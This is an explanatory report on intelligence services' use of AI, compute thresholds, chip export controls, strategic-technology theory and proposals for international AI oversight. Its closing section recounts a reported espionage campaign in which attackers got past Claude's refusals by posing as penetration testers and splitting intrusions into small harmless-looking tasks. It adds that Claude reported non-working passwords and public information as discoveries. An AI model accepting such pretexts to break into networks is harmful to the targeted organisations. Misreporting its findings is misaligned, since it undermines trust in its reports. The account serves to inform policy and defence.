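# Intelligence services, their computing power and the design of international AI oversight

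## What are security services, AI compute and international oversight?

Intelligence services are state bodies that collect secret information or act covertly, mostly against foreign targets. The wider term "security services" also covers domestic agencies, which look for spies and terrorists. Both kinds of agency now use advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some hold computing power in places that outsiders cannot enter. Governments have begun to discuss international rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Anyone drafting these rules has to decide whether they should apply to the services, and how far to rely on the services to catch other states that break them.

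### The services and their work

Intelligence officers sort their work by how they get the information. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting electronic signals, such as phone calls, radar emissions or the traffic on an undersea cable. The agencies that do this usually break into foreign computers too. Human intelligence comes from people, typically a foreign official or engineer whom an officer has persuaded to pass on secrets. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures, mostly taken by satellites and aircraft. Some are infrared images, which show heat, or radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud.

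Unlike intelligence collection, covert action aims to change something abroad. For example, a service might secretly fund a political party or sabotage a factory in a way that lets its government deny involvement.

The main services of four countries divide the work roughly like this:

| Country | Signals | Human sources | Imagery | Domestic security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which also leads on covert action | National Reconnaissance Office (runs the satellites); National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (analyses the pictures) | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) |
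| Britain | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) | Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence | Security Service (MI5) |
| China | People's Liberation Army; Ministry of State Security (MSS) | MSS | People's Liberation Army | MSS; Ministry of Public Security |
| Russia | Federal Security Service (FSB); military intelligence (GRU) | Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR); GRU | GRU and other parts of the armed forces | FSB |

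In practice, the divisions between services are less clear. China's MSS does the work at home and abroad that the United States splits between the CIA and the FBI, and it also hacks foreign networks. Russia's GRU has its own agents, hackers and saboteurs. Congress, the courts and some very large leaks have made far more public about the American services than about the others, so most published research on the subject draws heavily on American cases.

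### Compute, AI chips and classified networks

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI. Researchers measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. AI chips are processors that do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022.

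A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. In a long computation called a training run, chips process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the data well. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to produce an answer without changing them.

Training and running a model take very different amounts of computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes about two per weight for every token it handles. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and about 2 × 10¹¹ to produce each token of output, so training takes as much computation as thirty trillion tokens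 of use. A company with hundreds of millions of users will reach that total, and an agency that fed its intercepted traffic through the model might too, but a few thousand analysts typing questions will not get near it.

A state can also obtain a powerful model without training one. It can buy access, download a model whose developer has published the weights, or steal the weights, which may fit on a portable disk. A rule that limited only training would not restrict any of these.

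Even so, rules on AI often target compute, because the other ingredients, algorithms and data, are hard to control when anyone can copy them. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house, power and cool, and an inspector can count them. Very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. China is building its own supply chain around Huawei, so the bottleneck may not last.

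*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of a compute rule. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt development of AI much smarter than humans, and their limits are accordingly strict. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

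Counting chips could enforce such a ban because a run of 10²⁴ operations needs many chips to finish quickly. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so one chip would need about 32 years and a thousand chips would need less than twelve days. Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. With sixteen chips, the forbidden run would take around two years.

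However, thresholds of this kind become less effective over time. Algorithms and data improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, as Scher and colleagues concede. They propose restricting some AI research as well, which seems much harder to police because a research idea needs no building or electricity.

Some of the world's AI chips sit on classified networks. A classified network is a computer network with no connection to the public internet, on which a government allows its staff to keep state secrets. The United States runs several, including SIPRNet for material up to the level "Secret" and JWICS for "Top Secret". Governments isolate these networks with physical and legal barriers, including guarded rooms, encrypted links, security clearances for users, and tight control over anything that goes in or out. An AI company can normally see over the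 internet how customers use its model. Once a copy of the model runs on a classified network, the company can no longer see how it is used unless the government shares its records. A foreign inspector would be in a worse position than the company, with no right to enter the room.

### What an oversight regime does

An oversight regime consists of international rules on AI and the bodies and procedures that check and enforce them. The people who run it set the rules, collect declarations in which each state reports what it owns and what it is doing, verify those declarations, and respond to violations. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the agency's inspectors check the declarations, and its board can refer a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council.

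Scher and colleagues propose that a council led by the United States and China set the compute limits. States would report their chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The response to a violation would begin with familiar measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to the coalition disrupting the offending project.

Verification is the hardest of the four. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND and others, defines it as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. The paper covers only large-scale uses of compute, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a state has described its declared uses accurately, for example that a model really came out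 of the training run on file and that its safety test results are genuine. They must also check that the state has declared all its large uses.

Suppose a state reports 100,000 AI chips in five data centres. If it has another 10,000 in an unreported sixth building, those chips are undeclared compute. If it secretly trains a model in one of the five reported data centres, the compute is declared but its use is not. A meter or an inspector inside the data centre might catch that training run, but neither can help monitor the sixth building until someone finds it.

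Baker and colleagues caution that showing a model is within set limits does not show that it is safe. An inspector may prove, for example, that a training run stayed below some number of operations, or that a model scored below some mark on a test of dangerous abilities.

Governments have long relied on national technical means to find what another state has left out. These are a state's own tools for checking on others, such as satellites and signals interception. The phrase comes from the 1972 arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither side would admit the other's inspectors to its missile fields, so each agreed to let the other watch from outside and promised not to interfere. In effect, the two governments recognised part of their intelligence services' work in a treaty.

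### Where international oversight stands in December 2026

No treaty obliges a state to declare its AI chips, accept a limit on training or admit an inspector. Governments have instead produced appeals and voluntary declarations in the autumn of 2026.

On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, which the office of the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. This is close to the regime described above, though the appeal asked states only to explore it. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Russia or Britain.

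The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to hold everyone in the industry accountable according to their role, and to share warnings of serious incidents. Developers also promise to have a way to shut down their own models, including during training and internal use. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), six countries and ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it is too weak. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

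Support has grown since. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the day after the meeting, lists nine states, the first six plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government.

The wording shows that the commitment to verification is tentative. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include verification among the matters on which the signatories want "tangible and immediate results". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out the word in the same sentence. In every version, the list of promises contains nothing specific on intelligence or military use of AI, or on declaring chips.

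The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the broadest request on 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados. He called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. His term ends in December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

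A day later, Guterres called at the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He suggested starting with two new UN bodies, neither of which is an inspectorate: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. He also warned that algorithms increasingly shape life-and-death decisions in war, "from intelligence gathering to target selection", so he at least raised the services' own use of AI.

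### The problem of the services

If the United States and China agreed to a binding regime, few organisations would be better placed than the NSA or the MSS to check whether the other side was complying. They already intercept communications, employ hackers and have years of practice against each other. People who design such regimes count on these abilities. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police forces work together to locate the world's AI chips, and Baker and colleagues make national intelligence one of their six layers of verification.

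But intelligence services' staff can go to prison for describing their work, their computers sit on classified networks, and their governments often exempt them from AI laws. An intelligence service would therefore be an obvious place for a state to hide a forbidden training run. Every government negotiating oversight would know from its own services that the bodies best able to check on rivals are also among the hardest to inspect.

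## Why do governments treat some technologies as strategic?

Governments guard their intelligence services' secrets whatever the subject. Many now also regard AI itself as a matter of national security, which makes them even less willing to let foreign inspectors examine it. Officials call such technologies "strategic", usually without defining the term.

### Ding and Dafoe's theory

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to give the word a definite meaning. The two political scientists, then at Oxford, call an asset strategic when companies and individual branches of the military will not manage it well for the nation unless its leaders step in. They offer a rough formula:

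Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is an effect on other people that buyers and sellers leave out of the price. Nationalization is the degree to which that effect helps or harms one nation more than its rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

The formula multiplies its three factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. American infantry could not do without the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy such weapons, so presidents don't need to worry about the supply. ITER, a fusion project run by 35 nations, is important and too big for any company, but its results will benefit many countries. Aircraft engines score highly on all three factors. China's engine makers still trail the leaders despite years of state support.

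Ding and Dafoe describe three types of strategic logic, according to how the externality arises:

- Cumulative: early leaders pull ahead and latecomers face high barriers. Much of the knowledge behind stealth fighters is in the habits of the organisations that build them, so a rival cannot get it by stealing blueprints.
- Infrastructure: a technology improves many others, and whoever pays for it collects only part of the benefit. The German navy developed good radar in the 1930s but told the air force nothing about it. When British bombers raided Germany two days after war was declared, German radar detected them and no fighters took off.
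- Dependency: a few suppliers control something essential that has no good substitute. Before the First World War Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, and the British blockade cut Germany off from this ingredient of explosives.

The formula has no units, and Ding and Dafoe accept that nobody can fully test it, because so much else affects a country's wealth and power. It also advises leaders on when they should step in, but governments often choose badly. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Many of the tools were standard models with plenty of makers, and the limits held back new European suppliers who would have made the United States less dependent on Japan. Two years later, the closure of a clothing company called Avtex surprised the Pentagon. Avtex was the only producer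 of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets.

### How well AI chips, models and cloud services fit

AI chips fit the three logics best. Ding and Dafoe found that all three apply to computer chips generally, because only a few firms can afford to stay at the frontier, better chips improve many other products, and a handful of factories make the best ones. But the fit is weak in two ways. Private companies now spend so much on AI chips that it is hard to argue that the market under-invests in them. Dependency on chips also works more slowly than dependency on oil. A navy without oil stops when its tanks are empty, but a data centre under a chip embargo can keep running for years on its old chips and is mainly prevented from growing.

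The infrastructure logic is strong for frontier models, because the same model can write software, translate intercepted calls and help design drugs. Ding and Dafoe consider this the main reason AI is strategic. The cumulative logic is weaker because, although training is expensive, followers can catch up cheaply by learning from the leaders' models. The dependency logic applies to a company that rents access to a model over the internet, since it can lose that access in an afternoon. A company that has downloaded the weights keeps them, so they belong with stealth technology and other things that Ding and Dafoe leave out of the dependency type because a state need not keep buying them.

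Cloud services, which rent out computing power over the internet, create the most direct dependency, because the customer owns none of the hardware and the provider can cut off access. The case for treating computing power as strategic is weakest on rivalry, because the benefit does not stay with the country that designed the chips. A Malaysian data centre full of American chips may benefit Chinese tenants as much as American ones.

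### Nuclear technology

The United States has controlled nuclear technology more thoroughly than any other technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb programme. The commission owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that produced it. The act also banned patents on atomic weapons.

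Congress also created a category of information called restricted data, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. Ordinarily a document becomes secret when an official classifies it. Restricted data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, and stayed secret until the Commission released it. Lawyers call this "born secret", and the courts have never fully tested it. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb from public sources, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

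At the same time, the United States offered to hand the technology to an international body. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and its representative at the United Nations, proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which had concluded that inspectors could not reliably police rival national programmes because the same plant could serve a power station or a bomb. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. Baruch added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto.

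Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs before discussing controls, and he wanted to keep the Security Council veto. The Soviet Union was also secretly building its own bomb and did not want to admit foreign inspectors. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

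Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly on the atomic bomb for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from Klaus Fuchs and other spies in the American programme. General Leslie Groves, who had run that programme, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act also shut out Britain, a wartime partner, which tested its own bomb in 1952.

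Controls on nuclear materials worked better. A state needs large, costly plants to make enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and from the late 1950s international inspectors monitored a growing share of the civilian ones. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. Export controls and inspections explain only part of this, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb.

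Ding and Dafoe's formula fits this case poorly. They note that nuclear weapons may score low on externalities because states already take all the effects into account. By that measure, the technology that governments guard most closely may hardly be strategic. The formula shows where leaders still need to step in, and American leaders had already done so by 1946.

### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of making messages unreadable to outsiders, was once mostly the business of governments. The United States listed it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporting encryption software required a licence. The NSA advised on licence applications and had an interest in the outcome, since strong ciphers sold abroad made its interception work harder.

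The science stopped being secret first. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ had discovered the idea some years earlier but kept it secret. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan.

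By then the rules mainly hurt American companies. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American version but only 40-bit keys in its export version. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker has to try. Forty bits allow about a trillion keys, and 128 bits allow about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days on borrowed computers.

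In 1993, the Clinton administration had proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed for telephones. The chip encrypted calls with a strong cipher, but two government agencies each held half of a spare key to every chip. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with legal authority could record the block, collect both halves of the spare key and decrypt the call.

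Few people wanted to buy a Clipper telephone, because the US government had a key to it, and foreign customers had even less reason to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the strong encryption while sending a fake version of the data block that police needed to decrypt a call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, so a random fake would pass about once in 65,536 tries, and a computer could find one in under an hour. The administration soon gave up on Clipper.

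In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers had plenty of alternatives. In January 2000 the department let companies export ordinary retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time review. Researchers found in 2015 that many websites still accepted the weak ciphers made for export under the old rules, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

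### What made control hold or fail

Secrecy about nuclear technology and cryptography failed within a few years. Controls on nuclear materials lasted, but cryptography had no materials to control. The table compares both technologies with AI.

| | What a newcomer needs | Main customers | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material for nuclear bombs | Large enrichment plants or reactors | Governments | Very few |
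| Strong cryptography | A published method and an ordinary computer | Banks, companies, anyone online | Dozens of countries by 1999 |
| AI chips | Some of the world's most advanced factories | Mostly private companies | Few, though Huawei is growing |
| Frontier models | Thousands of chips, or a copy of someone else's model | Almost everyone | Several American and Chinese companies |

AI chips have a bottleneck like the one that made nuclear control possible, but their customers are more like those for cryptography. Private companies lose money whenever officials refuse a licence, so they lobby against the controls. AI models resemble cryptography much more closely than chips do, especially once the weights are public.

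Control also requires cooperation from other capable states. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but hardly any government with a software industry wanted to stop the spread of encryption. On AI chips, the United States has had some help, notably from the Netherlands, which blocks sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

### Chip export controls in late 2026

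The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and covered the weights of some models. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the special export category for model weights.

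In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, and similar chips. It had been refusing almost all applications, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it would consider each one on its merits. A seller could ship China and Macau no more than half as many chips as it shipped to American customers, and an American laboratory had to test a sample of each shipment.

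In November BIS tightened the rules on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 2009 it had held that selling computing power over the internet was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement (2026).

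The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s at one data centre or a linked group. With that many, a Chinese company could take about fifteen days to finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size that Scher and colleagues want to ban. BIS is trying to keep China behind the United States, which calls for a different limit from one meant to stop dangerous models everywhere.

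The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted from these countries.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is roughly the power a million H100s would use, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. The public evidence is indirect. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China, because many servers travel through other countries. These figures include ordinary servers, but the article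 calculates average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for units that came through Indonesia and Malaysia, which suggests they were AI systems. It also notes that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. If the estimate is even roughly right, inspectors who relied on sales records to count the world's chips would place many in the wrong country.

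The United States also bargains with export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It suspended the change that November as part of a trade truce in which China eased limits on rare earths, minerals that chip and weapons makers need. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the change on hold until 10 January 2027. Suspending a control as part of a trade deal makes it harder to persuade other governments that national security requires it.

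### The dispute over copying models

A developer can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT and Gemini, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but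 object that the companies broke the developers' terms of use and got around regional blocks, partly through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They advise American developers to share information about suspects and subtly alter the answers those users receive, which would also mislead honest customers suspected by mistake.

Some of the dates in the US government's accusation against DeepSeek look wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year, which may explain part of the mismatch.

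Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, also supports the general charge. It describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output and presents distillation as part of a Chinese effort to broaden the country's AI strategy and make up for American limits on chips. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and call distillation the core of the six companies' development work.

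Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, weakens chip controls because the developer needs less compute for its own experiments, though it still needs chips to train and run the copy. Distillation is also hard to prevent because companies make money by selling their models' answers, which a copier can use as training data.

The American response has given the intelligence services a larger role. In June 2026 President Trump told the defence secretary and the director of the NSA, among others, to work with companies to prevent the theft and copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). An international inspector might well ask to see the models and data centres that the NSA is helping to protect.

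### The case against treating AI as strategic

Critics of this approach think governments have picked the wrong precedent. Ding and Dafoe quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who compares AI to "the internal combustion engine or electricity" rather than to a weapon. Electricity changed every army, but no government put its electrical engineers in secret laboratories. Steel, explosives and computers also stayed largely in private hands. Armed forces bought them on the market and kept secret only the last few steps of turning them into weapons, such as the design of a particular bomber.

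On this view, a country gains most from AI by spreading it through its economy and armed forces. That could take decades if AI spreads as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and controls may hinder it. Ding and Dafoe think governments focus too much on dependency. Their example is chipmaking machines. American firms had about half of the world market, so a ban on selling to China could shift revenue to European and Japanese competitors and weaken the industry it was meant to protect.

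Critics also argue that export controls fuel the race they are meant to help the United States win, because each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chips and gives Huawei customers who might have preferred Nvidia. Beijing presents the controls as hostile. After the November rule, its foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the definition of national security and promised to respond, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks over new chip export* (2026).

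History only partly supports this argument. Britain had wanted to keep working with the Americans, and being shut out by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 strengthened its case for building its own bomb. But the Soviet programme began during the war, before the Act, and China published its "Made in China 2025" plan for high-technology industries seven years before the chip controls. Controls have probably sped up such races more often than they have started them.

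The comparison with electricity also has limits. Governments can hold back a rival's AI by withholding chipmaking machines made by one Dutch company, ASML, but no single supplier gave them that power over electricity. Some models are also already close to being weapons. Anthropic's Mythos can quickly find weaknesses across computer networks, and a hacking unit would need to add far less to it to make a weapon than an air force has to add to electricity to make a bomber.

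AI is like electricity in most of its uses and like a weapon in a few, so an oversight regime could try to cover only the dangerous uses. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed this approach for nuclear technology in 1946. It would have put uranium mines and enrichment plants under international control and left medical isotopes and small research reactors to national governments. This would be harder with AI, because the model that helps a hacker find software weaknesses is often the same one that helps a bank fix them.

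## What do intelligence services do with AI?

Intelligence services use AI mostly to transcribe, translate, search and summarise, much as a bank or a newsroom would. They now also use it to help break into foreign computers. There is little public evidence about these uses. Much of it comes from American officials speaking at conferences, who have budgets to defend and leave out anything a rival could use. Most of the rest comes from companies describing their own models.

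### Sorting intercepts

A signals agency collects far more than its staff can read. For decades its computers have filtered this material by searching for particular phone numbers or words, which misses anyone who buys a new phone and avoids those words. Language models can search by meaning. One program turns speech into text, another translates it, and a third scores each conversation for its relevance to a question, such as whether anyone is buying parts for centrifuges. Analysts then read the highest-scoring conversations first.

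Intelligence services can also use AI to search old recordings when new questions arise. If an agency learns that a furniture importer is a front company, it can go back through the past year's intercepts for conversations that nobody had a reason to read at the time.

David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, told a Washington conference in September 2026 that AI would let the agency "triage so much more". According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, he expects analysts will soon use it to weigh scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods allow, which can mean days or weeks of work. The NSA has published no figures on the time saved or on what the models miss.

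The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some for translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. It has also used AI to write an intelligence report with no human involvement, apparently for the first time, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Outsiders cannot judge the report's quality because the CIA has not published it. Semafor also reports that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were both using AI in 2024. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described more modest plans for analysts' AI "coworkers", which will help with basic tasks but "won't do the thinking", in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

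Rough arithmetic shows why AI appeals to intelligence agencies. Suppose an agency intercepts a million calls and messages a day, averaging 500 words each. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day gets through 90,000 words, so the agency would need about 5,600 analysts who know the relevant languages to read all 500 million.

If the agency gives the same text to a model with 100 billion weights, the model has to read 750 million tokens, at 1.5 tokens per word. Each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the total is 1.5 × 10²⁰, or 42 hours on one H100 doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Writing a 50-word note on each message would add 75 million tokens. Chips write less efficiently than they read, and if each written token takes ten times as long, the notes add another 42 hours. Four H100s would finish the job within a day. If these assumptions are too optimistic by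 a factor of four, the agency would need fourteen, still fewer than the sixteen that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities.

The agency would still need analysts. If 100 of the million messages matter, and the model finds 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, analysts would have about 10,000 messages to read. Fewer than one in a hundred of those would matter. Reading them would take 56 people a day, compared with 5,600 people for the full million. The five important messages the model missed would probably stay unread.

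A target can deliberately make the sorting harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a hypothetical country that uses AI to fake ten phone calls for every real one worth hearing. Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at RAND, thinks an agency intercepting these calls would need a human source to tell it which were real.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), from the same journal, warns that analysts may trust AI-written assessments too much because the writing sounds authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A model that invented signs of a coup, for example, could do serious harm.

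Even perfect sorting would not have prevented some famous intelligence failures. Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before 7 October 2023, and an analyst later reported that a Hamas training exercise matched it, but the people in charge did not believe these documents. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the services collected the right information but misinterpreted it.

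### Reading satellite pictures

Image analysts have a similar problem. Anyone can now buy commercial satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution, a square kilometre contains about 11 million pixels and a car covers roughly 15 by 6. A vision model learns from thousands of labelled examples what a tank or a missile launcher looks like from above, then marks likely ones in new images. Another common method compares two images of the same place and marks what has changed.

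William Adkins, the second-ranking official at the National Reconnaissance Office, described the task as finding "more needles in bigger haystacks" without enough people to look. His office also uses AI to test spacecraft, calibrate equipment and manage its growing fleet, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has more than 200 terabytes of data that companies can use to test their systems.

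These models are weakest on rare objects. There may be only a few pictures of a new type of missile launcher, and its owner will try to keep it under a roof or a net. Inflatable decoys can also fool software that has learned mainly from real equipment. The agencies do not publish their error rates, but outsiders can test similar models on commercial pictures. Outsiders can therefore estimate a service's abilities with imagery better than its abilities in most other uses of AI.

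### Breaking into computers

The most detailed public account of a state using AI to spy comes from Anthropic, whose model the spies used. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

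The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A human chose the target. The framework then split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude, which mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After one to four hours, a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and deciding whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A human approved what to take.

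Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by posing as employees of security firms testing clients' defences, and by keeping each task small enough to look harmless.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the hackers made the most important decisions. They mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so the benefit of using Claude was the labour it provided, which let a few people run many intrusions at once. Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims.

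The only source for this account is Anthropic, which sells both the model the hackers used and AI for cyber defence. It did not publish technical traces that other investigators could check, or explain how it linked the group to China. Still, it had little to gain from admitting that spies had fooled its model. Anthropic could see the operation only because the hackers used Claude over the internet instead of running their own copy of a model.

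Newer models can do more of the skilled work. Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws on its own in almost every piece of software the company's researchers tried, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Flaws that the software's makers don't know about are especially valuable to spies because nobody has fixed them, so intelligence services collect them for later use. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, which leaves the services fewer to use. Which side gains more may depend on how quickly people install the fixes, and Anthropic says the people who handle bug reports are already struggling to keep up.

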